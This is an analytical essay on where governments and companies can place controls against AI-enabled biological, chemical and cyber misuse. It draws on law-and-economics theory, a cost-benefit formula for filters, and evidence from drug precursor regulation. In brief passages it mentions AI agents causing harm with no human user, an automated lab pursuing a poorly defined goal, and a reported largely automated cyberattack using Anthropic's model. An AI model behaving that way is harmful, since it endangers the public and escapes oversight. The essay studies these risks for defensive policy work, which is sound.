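# Where to place controls on dangerous AI capabilities: compute, weights, outputs, materials or the final act

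## The path from chips to harm and three yardsticks for a control

Controls on dangerous AI capabilities are the laws, commercial checks and technical safeguards that governments and companies use to try to stop people from causing serious harm with artificial intelligence (AI). The usual concerns are biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Each attack is the last step in a chain. A company trains a model on computer chips, then keeps it on its own servers or publishes it. The model answers questions or carries out tasks, someone obtains any materials the attack requires, and someone carries it out. A control can be placed at any of these steps. The choice matters because the steps differ in who is in charge of them, how easily an attacker can get around a control there, and how many harmless people it affects.

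Researchers have divided the chain from chips to harm in several ways. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) splits it into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact, and classifies each intervention by the step it comes just before. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) starts with the attacker, who needs both AI and non-AI capabilities before there is any misuse to respond to. Both schemes follow the order of events. A regulator also needs to know what object a rule covers and who must comply with it. Dividing the chain on that basis gives five points of control: training compute, weights, outputs, material inputs and the final act.

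### The five points of control

Compute means the chips, software and data centres that AI runs on. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, which engineers often write as a power of ten such as 10^26. Chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out chips control this step. Governments can restrict chip exports, require a licence or a report for very large training runs, or oblige sellers to run know-your-customer checks, which verify who the buyer is and what the purchase is for. Controls at this step are appealing because chips are physical objects. Export controls work reasonably well where goods are material and traceable, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Few organisations can afford the compute for very large training runs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading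 system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. However, controls on compute apply far from the point of harm. The same chips train models for medicine and advertising, and compute is an increasingly limited proxy for risk, according to *Small models, big threats* (2026).

Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. At first only the developer has one, and the suitable controls are security standards against theft, limits on publication, and structured access, in which outsiders query the model without receiving a copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists all three, along with research ideas such as models that run only on particular hardware. If the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, nobody can recall them, and the developer also loses control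 over outputs. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that monitoring users, revoking access and screening answers all depend on the developer running the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that weights are better compared to encryption than to centrifuges.

Outputs are the text, computer code, designs, or actions in other software that a running model produces. Developer and user share this step, since one runs the model and the other writes the request. Developers train models to refuse some requests, filter questions and answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and sometimes offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get. But developers often lack context about a request. Anderljung and Hazell note that a question about the most effective ways to hack a network could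 come from a thief or from a security professional looking for weaknesses to fix. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, concedes in a 2025 brief that filters may block legitimate scientific queries at a high rate.

Material inputs are the physical things an attack needs. Some are precursors, chemicals with lawful uses that are also ingredients of a drug, an explosive or a weapon. Others are biological. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to specification, and synthesis screening means checking such an order against a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Suppliers of chemicals, DNA and equipment hold this step, including the makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory. Governments can license sales, require records, restrict exports or mandate screening. Such rules are older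 than the worry about AI. Export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Anderljung and Hazell note, bear mainly on chemicals and their precursors, and much less on information about them. DNA came later. On 5 November 2026 the United States issued a policy that obliges federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers who screen, as the Chinese science reporter 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed from *Science*. Covering everyone else is a job for Congress, according to the security non-profit NTI, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

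The final act is the release or the intrusion itself. The attacker controls this step, though the police may intervene first, and hospitals and network defenders can affect how much damage follows. Controls at this stage include criminal law, vaccines, software patches and emergency plans. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish avoidance (making the harmful use harder or costlier, which can include limits on materials), defence (making the attempt fail) and remedy (limiting the damage when it succeeds). Societies deal with most deliberate harm at this late stage. Anderljung and Hazell see good reason for this, because a late intervention can draw on more facts about what somebody is doing and so tends to affect fewer bystanders. But waiting is a poor plan when the first successful attack would be a catastrophe. There is a formal literature on this trade-off.

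### A biological attack and a cyberattack

A group that wants to start an outbreak could get information and advice from the outputs of an AI model, which depends on chips and weights. The group must still obtain biological material and equipment, do the laboratory work and release the result, and suppliers may be able to refuse to sell it what it needs. Chan and colleagues single out DNA synthesis as the step where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. The need for laboratory skill is another obstacle, perhaps a large one, but authorities didn't impose it and can't tighten it.

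A chokepoint is a step that nearly every route to the harm must pass and that few suppliers provide. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, calls synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks screening is necessary, but in 王's report she worries that the new policy leaves other routes to dangerous pathogens open, since scientists can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. A biological attack seems to require material inputs of some kind, though any particular input may be avoidable.

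When a group wants to shut down a hospital's computers, chips, weights and outputs play the same part as before, but there is no materials stage because malicious code needs no precursor from a supplier. The group does need some things from other people, such as the names and contact details of staff for deceptive emails. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that companies guard these details more closely, but no licensed supplier sells them. Control over outputs can also fail because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, an attacker with a capable open-weight model can work offline and outside any oversight. The remaining places for controls are then compute and weights, early in the chain, and defence against the final act.

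Defence can do more against cyberattacks than against biological ones, however, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker also finds them for the system's owner, who can repair them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how Anthropic, a leading AI developer, gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with offensive cyber skills so that they could strengthen their systems before the wider release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, calls this an ad hoc success because it depended on one company's decision. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI overall. Still, patching a computer system is easier than vaccinating a population, so the lack of a material step probably matters less for cyberattacks than it would for biological ones.

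### Enforceability, evasion and collateral cost

Enforceability is how well an authority can see the controlled thing, check compliance and punish breaches at a cost it can afford. Age limits on alcohol are easier to enforce in some places than others. An inspector can send a teenager into a licensed shop and suspend the licence if the shop sells them alcohol, but a private party has no inspector and no licence to suspend. Controlling a handful of chip makers is like policing the shop, while controlling a model that thousands of people have already downloaded is like policing the party.

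Evasion is how far a control's targets can still get what they want by substitution, concealment or moving elsewhere. Some controls work best when their details stay private. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of speed cameras, which lose much of their effect once drivers know where they are. Similarly, one of Monrad and colleagues' goals for 2030 is that a bad actor cannot easily identify which DNA providers might let an order through. Displacement occurs when a control merely shifts the activity to another supplier, input, place or method. It is easy to mistake for success, because an authority that counts only the sales of regulated shops will see a fall and conclude that the rule worked.

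Collateral cost is the harm a control does to people who have no harmful aim. When Anderljung and Hazell were writing, the image generator DALL-E 2 would not produce a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. One refused picture is trivial, but such refusals add up when harmful users are rare. The same paper cites a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that caught 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of other texts. Suppose a filter with those error rates handles 10,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. It stops two or three harmful requests and about 900 harmless ones. Such a filter is worth having only if stopping one harmful request justifies refusing some 350 harmless ones, which seems absurd for rude pictures but may not for weapons of mass destruction. This comparison is called targetedness, which is how much a control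 reduces misuse relative to how much it reduces legitimate use.

Doing well on all three yardsticks at once is hard. Monrad and colleagues aim to do so by 2030. They want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to keep cheap, easy access. Stricter matching would catch more dangerous orders but also delay more harmless ones.

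### Whom the control has to stop

A state has its own laboratories and specialists and can write its own licences. An organised group, such as a criminal gang or terrorist network, has some money and can divide the labour. A lone individual usually has neither. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help these actors in different ways. Lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting, but a lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Groups can pool skills to turn information into operations. States gain less relative to what they already have, but a modest improvement on large resources may matter more in absolute terms.

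Controls also differ in which actors they hinder. Chip export controls mainly affect states and large companies, since a lone individual would not be able to train a leading model anyway. A customer check at a DNA supplier is a serious obstacle for someone without an institution behind them, but a minor one for a government laboratory. A filter on a public chatbot does nothing against a state that trains its own model. Insiders are difficult for every control because they already have the credentials that the checks require. A control's good record against individuals is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against a state.

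There may also be no human attacker, only an AI agent, which is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, with little human supervision. Bernardi and colleagues note that in some cases of lost control over AI, there need not be a user. Chan and colleagues describe how an automated laboratory could produce something hazardous by pursuing a poorly defined goal, without anyone intending harm, though they add that no laboratory incident has yet demonstrated such failures. Threats of punishment and questions about a customer's purpose do little in such cases. Checks on the ordered item still work, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous sequence no matter who or what placed the order. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), once attacks run fully autonomously, their volume may also depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack.

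### Why the evidence is uneven

The attacks that worry governments most are rare, so there are few incidents to count, except for cyberattacks and fraud. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) places criminal misuse among the risks that have already caused harm to a considerable extent, and treats the conditions for a catastrophe as poorly understood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says Anthropic has reported a largely automated set of cyberattacks that misused its model in 2025. Even when incidents are recorded, their causes are hard to determine. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in recorded attacks could reflect AI assistance or better detection.

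In biology, law and ethics also limit what researchers can test. Researchers who tested whether AI helps people build a real weapon might violate national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the results could do harm. They therefore use what Bengio and colleagues call benign proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. These tasks measure uplift, the increase in what a person can do with AI help compared with the same person using other sources. Researchers also give models written tests. Models soon reach top scores on these, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds it hard to say what a top score implies, because the tests leave out so much of real laboratory work. Evidence about safeguards has a similar weakness, because there is no agreed way to judge whether they are effective,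 according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. None of these studies observes the harm itself, so conclusions about harm require further argument.

Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the chain. Formal theory shows which assumptions favour acting early or late, but it contains no observations. Restrictions on precursor chemicals provide natural experiments, in which researchers compare outcomes before and after a law changes. These outcomes are real, but they concern drugs and explosives, not AI. Enforcement records of chip export controls show only the breaches that authorities caught, so researchers must infer the rest. Measurements of training compute and capability test whether compute is a fair proxy for capability. Evidence on how weights spread shows how long control over them lasts. In adversarial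 tests, experts deliberately attack a safeguard, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these tests from benchmarks by this contest between person and model. They can prove that a filter fails, but if it holds, they show only that it withstood those testers. Audits and cost studies of suppliers measure how many comply and what honest customers pay. Randomised trials isolate what AI adds to a person's laboratory work, but they use volunteers and harmless tasks. Case reports of plots and attacks come closest to the final act, but they are few and over-represent people who got caught. Expert forecasts and surveys cover events that nobody has observed, but they depend on the respondents' judgement.

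## Theory of when to intervene

Economists who study law were asking when to intervene against dangerous behaviour long before AI became a concern. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, the stage of intervention and who intervenes. Of these three, the stage of intervention matters for deciding where to place a control.

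### Before the act, after the act or after the harm

Shavell's textbook chapter *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) explains when it works best for the law to prevent an act, penalize dangerous behavior whether or not it causes harm, or wait until harm occurs. A government can fence off a reservoir to keep people from polluting it. It can fine hotels that don't have sprinklers, whether or not there is ever a fire. For car accidents, courts mostly wait until somebody gets hurt and then make the careless driver pay.

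*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors for choosing between liability after harm occurs and regulation in advance: who knows more about the danger, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Whether an authority should intervene early or wait can depend on what it knows. If it knows little about an activity, it does better to wait, because any harm that occurs is evidence of danger. If it knows that an insecticide causes cancer and farmers do not, it has a reason to step in early, though it could instead tell the farmers. That alternative is less attractive for weapons, since a precise public warning may inform someone who would misuse it.

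A culprit's ability to pay can greatly affect whether a penalty deters them. In Shavell's example, an act gains someone 50 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society is better off without the act. If courts respond only to harm, the person faces a one-in-ten chance of losing everything they own, which deters only people with assets of at least 500. A certain fine of 100 for the act itself deters anyone with at least 50. The gap widens as the harm becomes rarer and larger. If the act had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm of 100,000, the expected harm would still be 100, but the threat of a lawsuit would deter only people with at least 50,000.

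Punishment after the harm works especially badly against someone who wants to start an epidemic. They could never pay for the damage, might escape identification and might not expect to survive. Prison addresses the lack of money, but not the other two problems. These are strong reasons to act earlier, though they don't determine how much earlier. Shavell's basic model includes only one act, but he notes that when several acts occur in sequence, preventing one can mean reacting to another, as when police stop a shooting because someone has brandished a gun. The same is true of the chain from chips to harm. For example, punishing someone for buying a restricted chemical without a licence may prevent an attack.

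Companies are easier to influence than attackers. AI developers, chip makers and DNA suppliers have assets, addresses and reputations, so the threat of a lawsuit can make them careful in ways that no inspector could check. Shavell gives the example of a restaurant, where an inspector can see the sprinklers but will probably miss the oily rags in the storage closet. Similarly, a regulator can verify that a DNA company screens its orders, but not that the employee who reads a strange order takes it seriously. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) recommends using both methods, because regulators lack information and lawsuits sometimes fail. Liability alone would be too weak here because the harm from an epidemic would exceed any supplier's assets, just as the harm from a nuclear accident could exceed the assets of the plant's owner. A fine for failing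 to screen avoids this problem because it only needs to exceed the cost of screening.

The main drawback of acting early is the number of people it involves. Most dangerous behaviour never harms anyone, so Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many accident cases if they judged the behaviour instead of the harm. His extreme example is a police officer in every car, which would prevent a lot of bad driving but be absurdly expensive.

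### Sellers as gatekeepers

When attackers are hard to deter, the people who sell to them may be easier to reach. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined rules that make private parties liable if they could have disrupted someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to the internet and sets out Kraakman's four conditions:

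- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter it.
- Private companies have too little incentive to prevent it on their own.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other sellers offer.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counts the cost to innocent third parties.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA fit these conditions fairly well. Punishment is a weak deterrent here, and a company earns nothing by turning away a paying customer. Reliability is the doubtful condition, since a refusal achieves little if another supplier takes the order. Chip makers are less suitable gatekeepers against misuse because they can find out who is buying, but not easily what the buyer will train.

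Kraakman distinguishes three kinds of gatekeeper: whistleblowers, who report suspected misconduct; bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds; and chaperones, who watch over a client during a long relationship. A chip maker with a list of forbidden customers is a bouncer. An AI developer that runs its own model can be a chaperone, because it sees what an account requests over weeks or months. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that filters would be more precise if they considered a user's behaviour across many outputs. This would also require the company to monitor its customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

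Badly designed liability can discourage gatekeepers from screening for misuse. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory messages that customers had posted on online services. In 1991, CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed, wrongly, that it could not screen what its users uploaded. In 1995, a court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it did screen messages, and acknowledged that the company might respond by screening less. A DNA supplier or an AI developer would have the same incentive if looking for misuse increased its legal exposure.

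*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) raises a more general objection. Gatekeeper liability supplements direct penalties for the wrongdoer, so it makes sense only if the combination deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives, which is hard to establish. This objection is weaker for catastrophic attacks than for corporate fraud, because direct penalties are a serious alternative to gatekeeping when a company has assets to lose, but a weak one against someone planning an epidemic.

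A greater difficulty is that gatekeepers can disappear. In the early 2000s, music-sharing software began to connect users directly, with no central service for a court to shut down. The company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain observes that the ruling had no practical impact on the distribution and use of such software. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers and ask them to write programs that could later be recalled or modified. Open-weight AI models likewise remove the developer as a gatekeeper, leaving only the sellers of chips and materials.

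### The Misuse Chain and its formula

Legal theory identifies the conditions that favour early action but does not quantify the trade-off. Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to do so. In their three-stage Misuse Chain, an attacker acquires the necessary capabilities, the misuse causes harm by some route, and other people then respond to it. Chips, weights, outputs and materials all belong to the first stage, so restricting chemicals counts as restricting capabilities, just as restricting chips does.

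Their test of a control is the product of two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

If the product is greater than 1, the harm the control prevents is greater than the good it destroys. The paper's verbal definition of targetedness, the percentage loss of use value divided by the percentage reduction in harm, is the inverse of its equation. The equation is the better version because a higher number means a better control.

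A hypothetical AI service receives one harmful request for every million harmless ones. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones has a targetedness ratio of 90. It is worthwhile if the average harmful request does more than about 11,000 times as much harm as the average harmless one does good (a million divided by 90). Closing the service blocks all requests, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and it is worthwhile only if the harm is more than a million times the good.

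| Change | Misuse stopped | Harmless use lost | Harm of a misuse at which the change pays, as a multiple of the value of a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no control to the filter | 90% | 1% | about 11,000 |
| From no control to a ban | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| From the filter to a ban | a further 10 points | a further 99 points | 9,900,000 |

A ban can be better than no control and still be much worse than a filter, because the filter already removes most of the misuse at little cost. If a harmless request is worth ten cents to the person who makes it, the filter is worth using once the average misuse does about $1,100 of harm. A ban is better than no control once that harm reaches $100,000, but it is better than the filter only once the harm reaches $990,000.

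Nobody knows the average harm of a misuse. Suppose that one harmful request in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe that costs $10 billion, and the rest lead to nothing. The average harm is then $100,000, the point at which a ban starts to be better than no control. If the true figure is one in a million, the average falls to $10,000, which is a tenth of what would justify a ban but still well above what would justify the filter. People who disagree about a ban may therefore differ only in their estimates of this probability, which no one has measured.

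Evasion also changes the result. If half of the blocked attackers find the same help elsewhere and the blocked honest users simply give up, the filter's threshold doubles to about 22,000. If honest users find a substitute just as often, the threshold does not change. Attackers probably try harder than honest users to get around a block, so the first, less favourable assumption seems more realistic for a control that is easy to avoid.

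For some systems, the value ratio alone is high enough to justify intervention. Anderljung and Hazell mention DeepNude, an application that removed women's clothing in photographs. Such a tool does more harm than good overall, so even a blunt ban on it is justified.

### Layers of controls

No control on the list stops everyone, so most proposals combine several. For example, suppose there are four barriers, each of which would stop half of all attackers on its own. If the barriers work independently, 1 in 16 attackers gets through (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). If they always fail together, half of the attackers get through, the same share as with one barrier.

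Reality is somewhere between these extremes, and even a little shared failure lets many more attackers through. If the four barriers all hold or all fail together in one case out of five and are independent otherwise, about 15 per cent of attackers get through, compared with 6 per cent under full independence.

Differences in skill among attackers can make barriers fail together even when the barriers share no technical fault. Suppose half of all attackers are novices, whom any barrier would stop, and half are experts, whom no barrier would stop. Each barrier tested alone would stop half of the attackers. Four barriers in a row would also stop only half, because the first would stop all the novices and the rest would face only experts. Multiplying the failure rates from separate tests would therefore overstate how well the barriers work together.

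Safety engineers distinguish several kinds of shared failure. In a common mode failure, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. In a common cause failure, a single event such as a flood disables several systems. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), who describe both in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, expect two AI models trained on the same data to have similar limitations. This is a problem for any plan in which one model checks another. A filter and a customer check at a DNA supplier have less in common, so they are more likely to fail separately, except perhaps against insiders.

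The people who operate the barriers can also affect each other. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a Virginia Law Review article about securities fraud, describes the lawyers, bankers and accountants working on the same transaction as interdependent. One may catch what another has missed, or each may check less carefully because the others are also checking.

Layers also add to the burden on honest people. If each of the four barriers wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless uses, together they stop almost 4 per cent. With one misuse per million uses, the first barrier is worthwhile if a misuse does at least 20,000 times as much harm as a harmless use does good. The fourth barrier faces far fewer attackers but nearly as many honest users, so it is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 155,000. This calculation assumes that everyone meets all four barriers, as with four filters on one chatbot. Barriers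 at different steps burden honest people less, because most people who ask a chatbot about biology never order DNA.

Adding barriers is also a slow way to reach a very low failure rate. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety engineering may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations. If each barrier stopped half of the attackers, matching that rate would take twenty independent barriers. A few strong barriers that fail for different reasons are a more realistic goal.

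### The case for acting early

Training compute is the earliest point of control, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make it attractive. It is detectable, because large-scale training often requires thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that consumes a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning that sellers can withhold it from someone, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, so governments can set thresholds and verify reports. Its supply is concentrated, because a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

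These properties make a rule on compute easier to enforce, but they don't affect whether it is well targeted. Sastry and colleagues seem to recognise this, as they recommend using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and leaving small-scale computing alone. They also list risks of the controls themselves, including threats to privacy, the concentration of power, and an incentive to divert or avoid the controlled chips.

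Specialised models can have dangerous capabilities while needing little compute. Anderljung and Hazell describe a case from 2021, when two researchers used a drug-discovery model to produce a list of more than 40,000 possible toxins in a few hours on a 2015 laptop. No plausible limit on training compute would have covered that model. However, anyone who wanted to make a weapon from the list would still have needed materials and laboratory skill. The case is good evidence against relying on compute controls alone, but weaker evidence against using them for large general models.

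A better argument for acting early is that governments sometimes cannot control the later steps. Nuclear weapons are difficult to defend against, and deterring their use by threatening retaliation is risky, so governments try to limit who can acquire them. Anderljung and Hazell think similar reasoning partly explains the American restrictions on chip exports to China. The United States cannot send inspectors into a Chinese ministry or punish its officials, but it can restrict what American companies sell. The argument is strongest for controls aimed at states, and it depends on the exporting country keeping its lead in the goods it withholds.

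Early controls are also easier to undo than some of the decisions they prevent. A government can lift an export restriction that turns out to be pointless, but a developer cannot take back published weights. When the danger is uncertain, this difference favours some caution about release, even if the expected harms and benefits look about equal. But researchers and small companies lose the use of the model while its release is delayed.

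### The case for acting late

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent advocates of downstream defence, which means protecting the places where attacks would land. They point out that a model cannot distinguish a phishing email from an ordinary marketing email, because the difference is in how the sender uses it. An email provider has more information, such as where a message came from and where its links lead. Anderljung and Hazell make a similar point about spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for a particular victim.

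Engineers who work on physical systems have long judged safety in context. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, the robot needs limits on how hard it can push a frail person. In the factory, the most important safeguard may be a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. An engineer could not tell which precautions the robot needs without knowing where it will work.

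Early controls lack this context, so they tend to be blunt. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a language model that is not allowed to produce any text related to violence (*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*). The rule might prevent some harmful content, but it would also stop the model from analysing a war novel.

Downstream defence has worked fairly well against frequent, minor attacks. Researchers at Microsoft and Google, whom Anderljung and Hazell cite, estimated that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering it. Governments can also learn from small incidents. In 2019, a Harvard student used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and officials took the comments seriously until the student revealed their source. The federal website for public comments now uses tests to block automated submissions,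 a fix that did not require restricting the language model.

But catastrophic attacks leave no room for such trial and error. Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting capabilities when the possible harm is very large, other measures do not work well enough, or a targeted restriction is available. They consider harm from chemical weapons difficult to limit because an attacker could strike in so many places. Downstream defence also depends on many people protecting themselves. A small clinic may install security updates months after a large hospital, whereas a control on a few suppliers protects both as soon as it takes effect.

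Some early measures avoid the choice by making later ones work better. An AI developer can keep records of outputs that police could request with a warrant, or put an invisible watermark in generated images so that social media companies can recognise them. Neither measure blocks anyone's use of the model, so both have a very good targetedness ratio. But they help only after the misuse has happened, which is soon enough to be useful against a fake photograph that circulates for weeks, and too late to prevent an epidemic.

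### Falling training costs and the adaptation buffer

The cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling, which changes the arguments for acting early and late. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations that depends on hardware prices (f_h), and algorithms turn those operations into performance p (f_a). Both functions improve every year.

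The falling cost of training AI models has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training an image classifier fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which benefits those with large budgets too. The biggest investors therefore tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and everyone else follows.

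How long a control on compute can delay a group depends partly on how quickly training costs fall. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train at first, and a group can spend $1 million. The cost has to halve between six and seven times before the group can afford it, which takes about 6.6 years if it halves every year and about 3.3 years if it halves every six months. A government could lower its compute threshold as costs fall, but the rule would then cover more and more harmless projects. The delay ends at once if somebody publishes or steals the weights of a capable model.

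The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argues for using this time to build defences instead of trying to prevent the spread permanently. Pilz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They want governments to set up ways for the largest developers to share information about emerging dangers, and suggest that those developers use their most advanced models for defence.

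This seems to be the most convincing way of combining early and late controls, but it depends on several assumptions. Developers have to notice the dangerous capability when it first appears. Defenders need access to the model or to what its developer has learned, so a restriction that also keeps them out wastes part of the buffer. Better models must also improve defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, so a defender with a better model could still lose. They also note that performance in some tasks reaches a ceiling. If a mediocre model is already good enough to help with an attack, the leading developer's much better model offers little protection.

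Delay has some value even if defenders make no progress. If a widely available capability would create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, keeping it scarce for three years avoids a risk of about 3 per cent. But the delay does not reduce the annual risk after those three years. A permanent reduction requires better defences or a control that does not weaken as training gets cheaper. Controls on materials are the obvious candidate, since a cheaper model does not make a restricted chemical any easier to buy. How long these controls remain effective depends on whether attackers can find another supplier or ingredient.

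## Natural experiments with precursor chemicals

Governments have restricted the ingredients of illegal drugs for almost four decades, which has given researchers many natural experiments. These are good evidence about how quickly people who badly want a restricted material find another way to get it, but weak evidence about chemical or biological attacks.

### How precursor rules work

The main treaty on drug precursors is the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking, which nearly every country has joined. It lists chemicals in two tables and obliges members to monitor trade in them. A government can ask for notice before the more tightly controlled chemicals are shipped to its territory, so it can check whether the buyer is genuine. National laws add licences for manufacturers and wholesalers, limits on how much a customer can buy, records of sales, and a duty to report suspicious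 orders. These laws also cover some processing chemicals that do not end up in the finished drug.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and lawful uses. Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, so companies may produce them but must declare large volumes and accept inspections. The convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Using a newly invented poison as a weapon is therefore already illegal, although inspectors are unlikely to be looking for it.

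The Australia Group is an informal arrangement in which about forty governments coordinate their export licences for chemicals, biological materials and equipment that could contribute to weapons. When one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This rule is meant to limit displacement, but the agreement is not legally binding and exporters outside the group can ignore it.

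Regulation 2019/1148 of the European Union (EU) has applied to explosives precursors since February 2021. Members of the public cannot buy certain chemicals above set concentrations unless their country offers licences and grants them one. Sellers must check that a business customer has a trade-related reason to buy, and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The public can buy some other chemicals freely, but sellers must still report anything suspicious.

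All these rules rely on suppliers to control access to chemicals, but they have different targets. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group mainly target states, while the EU regulation mainly targets individuals and small groups. Drug laws target illegal businesses that need the same ingredients month after month. Only the drug trade is large enough for researchers to measure the effects of controls in sales, hospital admissions and arrests.

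### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995, American authorities closed a company that was diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects of the shortage that followed. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent, and felony arrests for methamphetamine by 50 per cent.

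The price returned to its original level within four months, while purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. The price alone would therefore have understated how long the disruption lasted. The two economists also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, so even a severe shortage did not reduce every harm that people associate with the drug.

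A temporary shortage can still prevent a lot of harm. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered steadily over eighteen months, the intervention prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a worthwhile result from closing one company, though far from a permanent solution.

*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), a systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, reports that hospital admissions for cannabis, heroin and cocaine did not fall in the same period. A general change in hospitals is therefore an unlikely explanation. The effect of the closure is harder to separate from that of a federal law of the same year, which brought more products under control. Other studies in the review credit that law with a 48 per cent fall in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California and a 51 per cent fall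 in arrests. These studies and Dobkin and Nicosia's are probably measuring the same shortage, so they are not independent proof that both the law and the closure worked.

### Restrictions at the pharmacy counter

Small-scale producers also made methamphetamine from cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them out of customers' reach. Most of them also required buyers to show identification, and 24 required shops to log buyers.

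The states acted at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state that has just adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that have not. A national trend affects both groups, so it cancels out.

The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent but domestic production by only about 25 per cent, because small laboratories were the most likely to disappear. Dobkin and colleagues found no evidence that the quality-adjusted price rose, and no significant change in drug arrests or in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals. People apparently switched to methamphetamine from outside their state, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported growing imports from Mexico around this time.

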